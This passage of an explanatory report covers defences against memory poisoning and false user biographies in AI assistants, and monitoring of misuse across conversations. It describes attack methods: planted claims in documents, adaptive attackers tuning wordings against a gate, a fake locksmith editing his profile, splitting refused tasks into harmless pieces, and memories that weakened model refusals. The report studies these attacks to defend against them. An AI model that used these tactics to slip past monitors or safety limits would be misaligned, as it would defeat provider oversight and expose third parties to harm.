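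Hossain and colleagues also prove a limit on rules for accepting claims. Let F be the share of planted claims that a rule accepts, and R the share of genuine changes that it rejects. Then

F + R ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the total variation distance between the evidence from genuine changes and the evidence from planted claims. This is the most that the probability of any set of observations can differ between the two. It ranges from 0, when the two kinds of evidence look exactly alike, to 1, when they never look alike.

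The proof considers a rule that accepts genuine changes with probability 1 − R and planted claims with probability F. The rule can distinguish them only through the evidence, so (1 − R) − F can't exceed δ. Rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose the distance is 0.3 and a product rejects 10% of genuine changes. Then F is at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the product accepts at least 60% of planted claims. To accept only 30%, it would have to reject at least 40% of genuine changes, and its users would probably notice that it had stopped learning.

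The distance depends on the evidence a rule uses. Hossain and colleagues mainly study rules that use only a claim's channel and the time since something last confirmed the entry the claim contradicts. In a test that paired genuine changes with similar planted claims, they estimated a distance of 0.335 for this evidence, so the two error rates must add up to at least 66.5%. An origin filter accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes, which add up to almost exactly that minimum. For rules that use the whole history, the distance was at least 0.614, so the minimum is 38.6% or lower.

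These estimates are for one simulated attacker. An attacker who imitates genuine changes more closely reduces the distance between the two and raises the minimum chance of error. A clarifying question avoids this limit because it adds new evidence. In the theory, asking is worthwhile when the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the chance of error without asking.

### What the gate achieved

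The main test used 480 conversation histories from 96 simulated users, with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B generating the answers. An attack counted as successful only if the planted claim got into usable memory and then changed an answer.

| Measure | Origin filter | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|
| Successful poisoning, fixed attacks | 20.0% | 11.5% |
| Successful poisoning, attacks by 12 outside testers | 26.3% | 18.3% |
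| Successful poisoning, adaptive attacker | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Genuine changes followed | 74.1% | 83.5% |
| Sarcasm, typos and weak hints wrongly accepted | 19.6% | 8.9% |

Against fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the defense, CAPTURE is safer than the origin filter and better at following genuine changes in the user. Its security advantage disappears against an adaptive attacker, who has a copy of its trained weights and tries many wordings of the same claim to find one that the gate is likely to accept. The origin filter does 2.6 points better against this attacker, but that difference is too small to be reliable, so the two seem about equally secure, while CAPTURE follows more genuine changes. A system that simply favored recent information followed 85.7% of genuine changes but let 51.6% of fixed attacks succeed.

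Success rates differed widely between kinds of attack, which the averages don't show. When the planted text arrived in a document, the origin filter let 4.8% of attacks succeed, slightly fewer than CAPTURE's 7.0%. When an honest user pasted the attacker's words into the chat, the filter failed 43.6% of the time, while CAPTURE failed 17.5% of the time, or 38.1% under the adaptive attacker. Pasted text accounted for about half of CAPTURE's failures in the fixed test. Another 21% were slow attacks that repeated a small shift over many turns, which looks much like a person gradually changing their mind.

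Most of the benefit seems to come from training on labeled examples of genuine and planted claims. A simpler model with the same training but without the three timescales let 15.9% of fixed attacks succeed. In a replay of 40 people's real histories with planted claims added, CAPTURE's failure rate was 12% and the origin filter's was 15%, with wide margins of error on both.

### When the attacker owns the account

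CAPTURE's attackers are all outsiders, and Hossain and colleagues assume that these attackers cannot impersonate the user or falsify the user's answer to a clarifying question. Any conclusion about what the bound means for a hostile account holder is therefore an inference that no experiment has tested.

An adversarial user writes through the same channel as an honest one and chooses when to write. If they imitate an honest user perfectly, the total variation distance between the two users' messages is 0, and the rates of rejecting honest messages and accepting adversarial ones add up to at least 100%. A system that rejects 10% of what honest locksmiths tell it would then accept at least 90% of what imitators tell it. At a distance of 0.1, it would still accept at least 80%.

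In practice, imitation is rarely perfect. Someone pretending to be a locksmith has to keep the story consistent for weeks, and may get details wrong that a real locksmith would know. A longer history gives a checker more chances to notice such mistakes. But the figure of 0.614 for CAPTURE's history came from comparing genuine changes with an outsider's insertions, so it is weak evidence of how well a checker would detect a user who lies patiently.

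CAPTURE's other protections rely on the account holder's honesty. A burglar can answer a clarifying question with another lie, and can repeat a quarantined claim until the system accepts it. The gate is also most useful when a new claim contradicts an old entry, but if the burglar mentions the false job in the first week of a new account, there are no old entries to contradict. The gate might still slow the burglar down, which could deter casual abusers.

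### Storage rules, editing and change logs

Anthropic says that Claude does not store anything that violates its usage policy and tells the user when it can't save something for this reason. Claude's users can edit what it remembers, but developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform have more controls. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, they can see which agent and session a memory came from, restore an earlier version, and give an agent read-only access to a shared memory.

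The last two columns of the table are inferences from how these measures work.

| Measure | Against an outsider's planted entry | Against an adversarial user's own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on storing content that violates the usage policy | Can block openly harmful text, but not a plausible false fact | Can block openly harmful text, but not a false job |
| Reading, editing and deleting by the user | An honest user can remove the entry after noticing it | The user keeps whatever helps and deletes the rest |
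| Change log and rollback for developers | Can lead to the session that wrote the entry and undo the change | Keeps a trace of edits, but can't show whether a claim is true |
| Read-only memory for an agent | Stops the agent from saving planted text there | Stops the user from changing it through the agent, but also stops it from adapting |

According to *Memory Versions* in Anthropic's developer documentation, every change to a memory adds a version to the log. The version records whether the memory was created, modified or deleted, and who made the change, which can be a person, a service account, an access key or an agent's session. For a session, the log doesn't name the person who started it, and an auditor has to look up the session to find out whether the agent was repeating the user or a web page. Versions remain for a set period after someone deletes the memory, although a developer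 can blank out their content.

Editing is the only one of these measures that gives an adversarial user a new ability. Suppose the burglar once mentioned a shift at a warehouse, and Claude saved it. He can delete that topic and leave the ones about vans and invoices. The record then looks more consistent than his conversations were, so a later check for contradictions has less evidence to examine. An auditor who sees only the current profile can't tell that he deleted anything.

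Honest users need the same right to revise or delete entries, because assistants get things wrong and people are entitled to remove private facts. Claude also never saves criminal history, so a burglary conviction would not appear beside a user's claim to be a locksmith. A provider could keep a protected history of edits for safety checks, like the developer log, but would then retain information that people thought they had deleted. In CAPTURE, users can likewise revise or delete every entry, while entries the system drops remain in a log that can't be used for answers.

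### Filtering entries before they are stored

A filter can apply a storage rule more systematically by checking each proposed entry before it reaches memory. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested this in coding assistants. The user in the study was an honest developer who asked an assistant to remember an insecure shortcut because it made debugging easier. The tests covered ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in mid-2025, and Qwen-3.5-Plus and Grok-4.2 in spring 2026.

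Storing insecure coding preferences in memory raised the share of vulnerable code by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and programming language. The preferences were also hard to remove through conversation. When the researchers told ChatGPT and Gemini to remember a different coding preference, both kept the old one as well. When the new preference directly contradicted the old one, ChatGPT replaced the old one every time. Gemini kept both, but its code became about as secure as it had been without memory. Adding up to 14 harmless preferences to ChatGPT's memory did not weaken the effect of the insecure one.

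The filter was another language model, which read each proposed entry and judged whether it could lead to insecure code. It caught all 29 risky entries in the ChatGPT test and all 28 in the Gemini test, taking an average of 1.5 and 2.9 seconds per entry. Blocking those entries eliminated the vulnerabilities they had caused. A general instruction to write secure code was less effective, lowering the average vulnerability rate by 19.7 to 33.6 points. In ChatGPT, it also made more programs fail their ordinary tests.

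The filter's perfect score on 29 entries is weaker evidence than it looks, because a filter that misses one risky entry in ten would still catch all 29 about 5% of the time. All the entries were risky, so the result doesn't show how often the filter would block a harmless preference. The entries also named the insecure practice openly, so the test didn't cover disguised ones.

The filter worked because the danger was visible in the entry itself. Anyone who knows encryption would see a note about a weak method as a warning sign. A note that someone repairs locks gives no such warning. The memories that weakened refusals in PS-Bench were also truthful and harmless, so they contained nothing for a filter of this kind to catch. Blocking every mention of a job or hobby would work but would leave very little to personalize.

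### Testing whether an entry changes the answer

An auditor can find out what a memory entry does even when it looks innocent and nobody can tell whether it is true. Asking the assistant is a poor way to do this. When Chen and colleagues stored an insecure preference in memory, ChatGPT mentioned it in 2.3% of its outputs and Gemini in 10.3%. Both mentioned it more than half the time when the preference was in the user's message instead. A developer who had forgotten an old entry would seldom learn that it had shaped the code.

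CAPTURE uses removal tests. For up to three entries that it cites in an answer, it writes the answer again without that entry and calculates

influence = U(answer with the entry) − U(answer without it)

U scores how well the answer suits the user. If removing an entry leaves the answer unchanged, CAPTURE stops citing that entry as a reason. It also becomes less likely to retrieve entries that repeatedly make no difference.

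The test is useful but far from exact. When independent annotators marked which entries an answer needed, the size of the influence score ranked a needed entry above an unneeded one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The extra writing takes about one of the 2.5 seconds that CAPTURE adds to each turn. Removal tests also do little to stop poisoning, since the success rate of planted claims rose by only 0.6 points without them.

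U measures how well an answer suits the user, so a high influence score can't show that an entry has weakened a safeguard. An auditor could adapt the test by sending a borderline request with and without the entry and comparing the refusals. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a similar comparison to identify memory-induced violations. Suppose the model explains how to open a lock without leaving traces, but only if the profile says the user is a locksmith. The answer then depends on a claim that nobody has verified. The provider can decide whether such a claim should count for that request without deciding whether this user is lying.

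Removing entries one at a time could miss the problem. If a profile mentions the job, the van and the invoices, the assistant may give the same answer after any one of them is removed, so each would appear to have no influence. The auditor would have to remove related entries together and repeat each test several times. Providers could avoid doing this on every turn by testing only requests where a wrong guess about the user would do serious harm.

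## Detecting harmful patterns across a user's conversations

Stateful monitoring judges each request together with earlier ones from the same account, while a profile audit checks what the system has stored about the user. The burglar who poses as a locksmith can delete the entry about his warehouse job from his profile, but if the provider keeps a separate record of requests, a monitor can still connect his question about alarms in week two with his question in week six about opening locks without leaving traces.

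Requests that pass one at a time can be alarming together because weak evidence adds up. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is hostile, and a hostile user is twice as likely as an honest one to send a certain request. One such request raises the chance that the sender is hostile to only about 2 in 10,000. Ten of them, if they were independent, would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 9%. But real requests aren't independent. A locksmith who asks one question about locks will probably ask nine more, so the tenth is much weaker evidence than the first. Stronger evidence comes from combinations of requests that an honest job doesn't explain.

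*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a case in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do. Repeated attempts also leave a pattern. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A filter that checks each message separately can't detect this repetition.

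### Safety summaries in ChatGPT

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and in May 2026 it added a form of stateful monitoring to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but doesn't say how long.

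OpenAI keeps the summaries separate from personalization and long-term memory because they exist to record safety context and it wants their scope to stay narrow. The separation probably also keeps a note about a user's crisis from turning up when they ask for a recipe, as an ordinary memory might, and prevents an adversarial user from changing the safety record just by editing their profile.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that it wrote to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

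| Where the warning signs appeared | Improvement, suicide and self-harm | Improvement, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| In separate conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These are relative improvements, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. But since no rate can exceed 100%, a rate that grew by 52% must have started at 66% or lower. ChatGPT had therefore missed the intended response in at least a third of the harm-to-others tests that spanned several conversations. OpenAI picked hard cases, so this is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT failed in everyday use.

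In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone who has done nothing wrong. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI wrote in May that it "may explore" similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. It already had other checks on biology. NTI's *Risky Business* describes automated monitoring that flags biology-related conversations, and says OpenAI can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police.

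The closest later work is on systems for businesses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August, with a rollout planned to start in September. The system looks for patterns across related interactions from customers whose prompts OpenAI has promised not to keep. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that it doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans. Anthropic is building a similar service that looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, among other things, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Neither company has published detection rates for these systems.

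### Judging the account instead of the request

Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark provides detection rates, though for simulated users. Its attacker wants help from a strong model that would refuse the full task, so the attacker uses a weak model without safeguards to split the task into harmless-looking pieces and combine the strong model's answers. To test this fairly, the team needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer and a safeguarded model refused. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 in biology, along with some in cybersecurity.

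GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly and up to 50.6% when the questions were split into separate requests. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers may be guesses. Crescendo, which escalates within one chat, reached only 13.0% on the same model. A model that is good at refusing may be more vulnerable to split tasks than to escalation.

The detection test measured how well detectors could distinguish pieces of the refused questions from pieces of similar questions that models normally answer. The team scored each detector by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. When judging one request at a time, the filter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after the team trained it on examples of the attack.

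They then gave the detector a memory of each user. A simple version kept only the most recent requests, so harmless chat could push out the revealing ones. A better version, the stateful buffer, scored every request and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old. A language model then read them together and decided whether the user was harmful. With Llama 3 70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 when classifying single requests to 0.86 when classifying users. The trained Llama Guard, a much smaller model, gained only 0.03, so the history seems to help most when the model can work out what the requests have in common.

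An AUC of 0.86 still means that a randomly chosen honest user looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen hostile one about one time in seven. False alarms rose substantially for every detector tested when an adaptive attacker mixed in many harmless requests. An adversarial user building a false biography would produce a lot of harmless chat even without trying to evade detection.

The buffer also relies on each user keeping one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) relaxed that requirement with a monitor that groups related activity from different accounts and occasionally asks a language model to examine a group. In simulated traffic with automated attackers, it caught cyber misuse about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic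 grew. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) found that when a service can't link activity to one actor, monitoring can't reliably stop misuse without also blocking too many honest requests.

### The shape of a conversation and the timing of a flag

A monitor can also follow how a conversation moves and pay less attention to what any message contains. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tried this in June on 7,525 Crescendo conversations in which one model played the hostile user against four open models. They turned each message into a list of numbers, v, so that a conversation of N messages became a path through points v₁ to v_N. One of their measures, directness, is

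‖v_N − v₁‖ / Σᵢ ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖

The score is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last, divided by the length of the whole path. A conversation that moves steadily toward one subject scores near 1, while one that wanders and returns to its starting point scores near 0. Other measures tracked sudden jumps and long runs in which one of the numbers kept falling.

Classifiers trained on these measures separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.99. Nearly all of this performance came from conversation length, because failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. That comparison left out nearly nine in ten of the successful attacks, which had ended sooner.

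The remaining signal appears early. The classifier's AUC was 0.61 with the first two turns alone, whereas Llama Guard 4 was no better than chance with the first four. But every conversation in the study was an attack, so the classifier predicts only whether an attack will succeed. Nobody knows how it would score a locksmith's conversation, or a student's that moves just as steadily toward a difficult subject. It would need testing on harmless conversations before a provider could use it to flag users.

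Monitors that can identify harmful transcripts may still flag them at the wrong time. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In each harmful transcript, they marked a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completes the goal. A flag counts only if it falls inside this window, because an earlier flag interrupts someone before the agent has done anything wrong and a later one can't undo the harm. On tasks that a hostile user had split into pieces, their proposed monitors reached an AUC of 0.95 for telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, yet all 17 monitor setups were poor at flagging at the right moment.

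### Why most flags can be wrong

Pramod and colleagues also point out that misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark. This changes what a flag means. Let π be the share of users who are hostile, r the share of hostile users that a detector flags, and f the share of honest users that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 95% of hostile users and 1% of honest ones. Among a million users, it would flag 95 of the 100 hostile users and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or about 0.9%, would be correct.

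Catching all 100 hostile users would raise that share only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms raises it far more, as the table shows for the same million users.

| Honest users flagged by mistake | Number of false flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% |

Pramod and colleagues allow false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is reasonable for comparing monitors but would be far too high for deciding whom to ban.

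Repeated monitoring can increase the number of honest users who are wrongly flagged. If a detector checked every account once a week and each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 41% of honest users would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as locksmiths, nurses and security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles what the detector looks for.

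The detector's flags are right more often if it runs only after a borderline request. If 1 in 100 people who make such requests is hostile, 49% of the flags are right, with the same error rates as before. This is a good argument for checking a user's history only when a request raises a serious concern, as OpenAI says it does with safety summaries.

A second check by human reviewers also helps. Suppose they confirm 90% of the correct flags and wrongly confirm 1% of the false ones. Of the 10,094 flagged accounts, they would confirm about 86 hostile users and 100 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the confirmed accounts would still belong to honest people. The real result could be worse, because reviewers read the same conversations that led to the false flags.

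### Bans and milder responses

The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. With 105 honest users flagged for every hostile one, banning everyone flagged makes sense only if stopping a hostile user prevents more than 105 times the harm done by banning an honest one. That may well be true if the hostile user is seeking help with a biological weapon. But refusing the dangerous request would prevent much of the same harm, and an honest user would lose one answer instead of an account.

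Providers do have such milder options. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce, for example, spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop Claude from responding. It also sends warnings, which for developers' accounts are based on continuing levels of violations across the whole account. A warning gives an honest user a chance to explain, but a hostile user also learns from it that the provider has noticed them.

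OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag accounts or conversations, which trained staff then read in context, including patterns of behavior over time. The staff may dismiss the flag or pass the case on. If they find an offense that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others.

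Suspending an account can still come too late, because the user keeps any instructions the model has already given. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons and that some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but, according to the report, didn't notify the authorities, which the law didn't require.

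### Appeals and privacy

With error rates like these, appeals are part of the detection system, because they are often the first chance to correct a false flag. Both companies accept them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that appeals in the first half of 2026 amounted to about 3.5% of the company's bans, and that Anthropic reversed about 11% of the appealed bans. The 11% isn't an error rate for the other bans, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest user may give up. The figures also don't separate out bans based on a pattern across conversations.

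Users can appeal a decision about a single message by explaining what they meant, but a decision based on a pattern across conversations is harder to appeal. If the company says only that the account looks suspicious, the user has little to respond to. A more detailed explanation would help honest users, but hostile users could use it to avoid detection. Safety summaries raise a similar problem because OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct them.

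Stateful monitoring also requires a provider to keep conversations that it might otherwise delete. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had no retention. It has since agreed to let eligible customers use two of these models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, without retention until its planned business service is ready. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires retention.

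A time limit protects honest users but also restricts what a monitor can find. At the end of the false locksmith's six weeks, a 30-day window would have lost the first 12 days, including the week when he made up the job. Keeping only the most suspicious requests for longer, as the stateful buffer does, would use less storage than keeping everything. But those are probably the requests that honest users would least want a company to keep, and they might not include the mention of a job.

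The new business services try to separate detection from access to the content. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and customers can choose to share the underlying conversations if they appeal. Anthropic's planned service sends flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. This should work well for a bank looking for a rogue employee or a stolen password, but less well if the customer is the attacker, because the alert would go to the person it was about.

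## Keeping safety limits out of reach of learned preferences

Monitoring and bans take effect after someone has started to misuse an assistant, but a provider can also limit in advance what a profile can change. Learned preferences should affect only which answer the assistant picks from those the provider considers safe. For example, a user can teach an assistant to be blunt, brief or technical, but this should not make it more willing to help with a poisoning.

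### A risk limit that the profile cannot move

CAPTURE, the memory system that judges whether new claims about a user are genuine, also applies this principle when it answers. Hossain and colleagues have the model write eight candidate answers to each request. One scoring model estimates the personal benefit of each answer y, written r_p(y), and a separate filter estimates its risk, r_s(y), from 0 to 1. The system then picks the answer with the highest value of

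α · r_p(y) − β · r_s(y), among answers with r_s(y) ≤ τ

The weights α and β are 1 and 2, and the risk limit τ is 0.35. If all eight answers are over the limit, the system refuses. The profile can affect the benefit score but cannot change τ.

Suppose the locksmith asks how to open a lock without leaving traces, and the model drafts three answers. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Benefit | Risk | Weighted score | Within the limit |
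|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.15 | No |
| General explanation of how locksmiths avoid damage | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Yes |

The weighted score alone would select the full instructions, but with the limit, the system gives the general explanation. If six weeks of shop talk raise the benefit of full instructions to 1.00, their score rises to 0.20, but they are still over the limit. If the system learns that this user finds general explanations nearly useless and lowers their benefit to 0.40, their score drops to 0 and the system refuses. Learned preferences can therefore affect only the choice between the two permitted answers. A weight on risk can't ensure this alone, because a user can push the benefit high enough to outweigh the risk.

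Hossain and colleagues tested the limit by removing it, using two small open models and simulated users whose preferences conflicted with a safety rule. The attack success rate rose from 8.0% to 23.0%. The system also followed more genuine changes in users' preferences (87.5%, up from 83.5%) and refused fewer harmless test requests (4.8%, down from 9.0%). For requests about weapons, the limit's protection clearly justifies the reduced personalization and extra refusals, but the case is less clear for requests about locks.

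The limit did little against preferences that an outsider had planted. Hossain and colleagues credit it with keeping most poisoned memories from producing harmful output, but removing it raised successful poisoning by only 1.0 point. Their poisoning measure counts any answer that follows the planted preference, including answers that are wrong for the user but not dangerous. A limit on risk can't catch those, and they probably made up many of the answers counted.

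### The 2023 proposal and its three tiers

The idea is older than the memory features it now applies to. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed three tiers of rules at a time when ChatGPT did not yet adapt to individual users:

- Tier One covers content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence. The company that provides the model must restrict it.
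- Tier Two covers restrictions and requirements that the model provider, or a company building an app on the model, chooses to add.
- Tier Three covers the user's own preferences.

No rule may override one in a higher tier. If the provider has ruled out advice on making bombs, a user can't personalize the model into giving it. Kirk and colleagues also argue that having some rules that never change would help regulators. A system that keeps adapting to millions of people will be hard to evaluate, but regulators can check a constraint that applies to every user and survives every update.

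The proposal leaves open how to decide which risks belong in which tier, except for risks that are already illegal. This is a large gap because legality is a poor guide to danger. A lesson on opening locks may be legal, so a restriction on it would have to come from Tier Two, where each company sets its own rules. Kirk and colleagues also expect enforcement to be imperfect, since anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an open model without the upper tiers.

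### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, similarly separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the order of authority since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, and nobody can override the root level in any conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates the difference with two requests. The model should generally agree to write a harsh comic roast, even though a low-level default discourages abuse, but the safety rule takes priority if a user asks for help making a bomb.

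Most of the fixed rules are prohibitions, but some concern the user's own welfare. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages behavior likely to increase isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even when the user sees the assistant as a companion. A lonely user may sincerely want that reliance, and months of chat may show it, but that preference isn't supposed to override the rule.

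Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to judgment. It sets a few hard constraints, things Claude should never do, but most of it covers factors Claude should weigh. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic may add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Claude should put these ahead of general helpfulness, though they should never conflict with the constitution. A false biography should therefore not affect the hard constraints, but it can still affect the weighing, where Claude can take unverified reasons into account.

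Both documents describe what the companies intend. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how closely its models follow the Model Spec, which the company treats as a goal to keep working toward. Under a published order of authority, unlike under CAPTURE's limit, the model that reads the profile must also notice when a hard rule applies. In PS-Bench, memories of hiking led a model to treat a harmful request as a question about campfires. This kind of mistake can lead a model to break a rule that it would never knowingly override.

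### The argument for a fixed limit

The case for keeping learned preferences away from safety limits has three premises:

1. Most of what a system learns about a user comes from that user, who may be lying.
2. If the record can relax a limit, then anyone who can write the record can relax it.
3. For some requests, answering the wrong person does far more harm than refusing the right one.
4. So, for those requests, the record should not be able to relax the limit.

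For the locksmith, the first two premises clearly hold, since anyone can spend six weeks mentioning vans and invoices. The third is doubtful. In the earlier calculation, treating the record as genuine raised the acceptable harm from 1.5 to 15 times the benefit. Below that range the model can answer a complete stranger, and above it even a genuine record isn't enough. So a fixed limit hurts a real locksmith only when the harm is within that range, where relying on his record would have gotten him an answer.

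A nurse who asks what dose of a drug would be lethal may be checking a prescription. Even if her profile is entirely true, her job is only weak evidence of her purpose, because nurses can be suicidal too, and a few want to harm someone. The safety limit would probably still allow much of what she needs for the prescription, such as the usual maximum dose and the signs of an overdose. But if she needs the exact lethal dose for a toxicology course, the limit would block a legitimate request.

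The novelist who wants a convincing poisoning scene loses less. The assistant can learn her taste for grim subjects and realistic dialogue without any change to the limit, and a scene can be convincing without a method that readers could follow. She is more likely to be hindered by a filter that misclassifies dark fiction as a real plan. Moving the limit for her would be a bad remedy, because anyone can claim to be a novelist. A filter that better distinguishes stories from instructions would help her and everyone else.

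In the last case, the profile is a reason for more caution. Someone who has told the assistant about a history of alcohol addiction asks for ideas for a fun evening. A list of cocktail bars is harmless for most people, so a limit that ignores the profile would allow it. The argument is only against letting a record make the model less careful, so it gives no reason to ignore a record that should make the model more careful.

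### When safety depends on knowing the user

Two benchmarks show how often models miss this kind of danger. *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models with simulated users who disclosed a severe allergy, a phobia, a physical limitation or a trauma. After a few trivia questions, the user asked whether to do something that would be dangerous for them in particular. To pass, a model only had to mention the problem and take it into account.

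The models passed 75.1% of the time on average when the user mentioned nobody else, but only 43.2% when the user mentioned three people who loved the activity. Mentioning three people with unrelated tastes lowered the pass rate much less, so the drop came from the conflict rather than the extra text. The models seem to have treated a peanut allergy and a friend's love of peanut sauce as two preferences to balance.

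A general safety instruction hardly helped. In a test of six models on scenarios involving two other people, the pass rate was 47.8% with no instruction, 51.5% with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, and 94.6% with a request to consider the user's personal risks. The models could evidently use the information about those risks when prompted to consider it. All ten models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The judge, Llama 3.1 405B, was also one of the models tested, and it ranked first.

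Newer models still have a version of the problem. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, took real requests for film recommendations from Reddit and assigned each user one of 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore. For a given sensitivity, a film's risk is

risk = max(g, t)

where g is a score from 0 to 1 drawn from a parents' guide, and t is 1 if a public database lists a specific trigger, such as needles or the death of an animal, and 0 if it doesn't. A film counts as unsafe for that user from 0.66 upward. A mild comedy with one injection scene is therefore unsafe for someone with a phobia of needles and fine for everyone else.

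On average, 35% of GPT-5.2's top five film suggestions were unsafe for the user who asked. After Hao and colleagues trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to filter films by sensitivity, its rate was 1.2%. Its suggestions were somewhat less relevant, though. Its top ten contained 11.1% of the films that Reddit users had recommended, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2. The safety comparison also favors the trained model, because the researchers used the same risk scores to train and grade it. The labels are noisy too. In a check of 50 cases, human reviewers found that the films kept as acceptable answers respected the user's sensitivity only 74% of the time. But when people rated the suggestions of two other models trained in the same way, they found violations in under 0.5%.

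These results are a serious objection to any safety system that ignores the user's profile. A single limit for everyone will be too loose for some people, and no general instruction to be harmless seems to fix that. But in both benchmarks the right use of personal information was to rule answers out, so the results don't show that a profile should allow answers the system would otherwise refuse.

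### Letting a profile add caution but never remove it

A one-way rule follows naturally from this. The profile may make the limit stricter than the general one but may never make it looser:

limit for this user = min(general limit, limit suggested by the profile)

If the general limit is 0.35 and a user's history of addiction suggests 0.20 for questions about alcohol, the assistant uses 0.20. If a user's record of locksmith work suggests 0.60, the assistant still uses 0.35. This way, users who honestly disclose an addiction can still be protected, and a burglar gains nothing by falsely claiming to be a locksmith.

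OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for teenagers. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 on top of the safety rules for everyone. Under these principles, the model refuses to take part in role-play about self-harm or to help conceal harm. However, whether a fact adds or removes caution depends on what the service assumes at the start. If it treats users as adults by default, signs of youth add caution, but if it assumes that a user may be a child, a claim to be 35 removes caution and deserves no more trust than any other unverified claim. A one-way rule therefore works only if the general limit is already strict enough for an unknown user.

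The rule also needs a definition of "never remove." People recover from illnesses, and assistants record things that were never true. If entries could only tighten the limit, a long-standing user would end up with a very cautious assistant. Deleting an entry should return the limit to the general level but not loosen it beyond that. However, someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts last month could then delete the entry before asking about lethal doses. A record kept outside the profile, like OpenAI's safety summaries, could guard against this.

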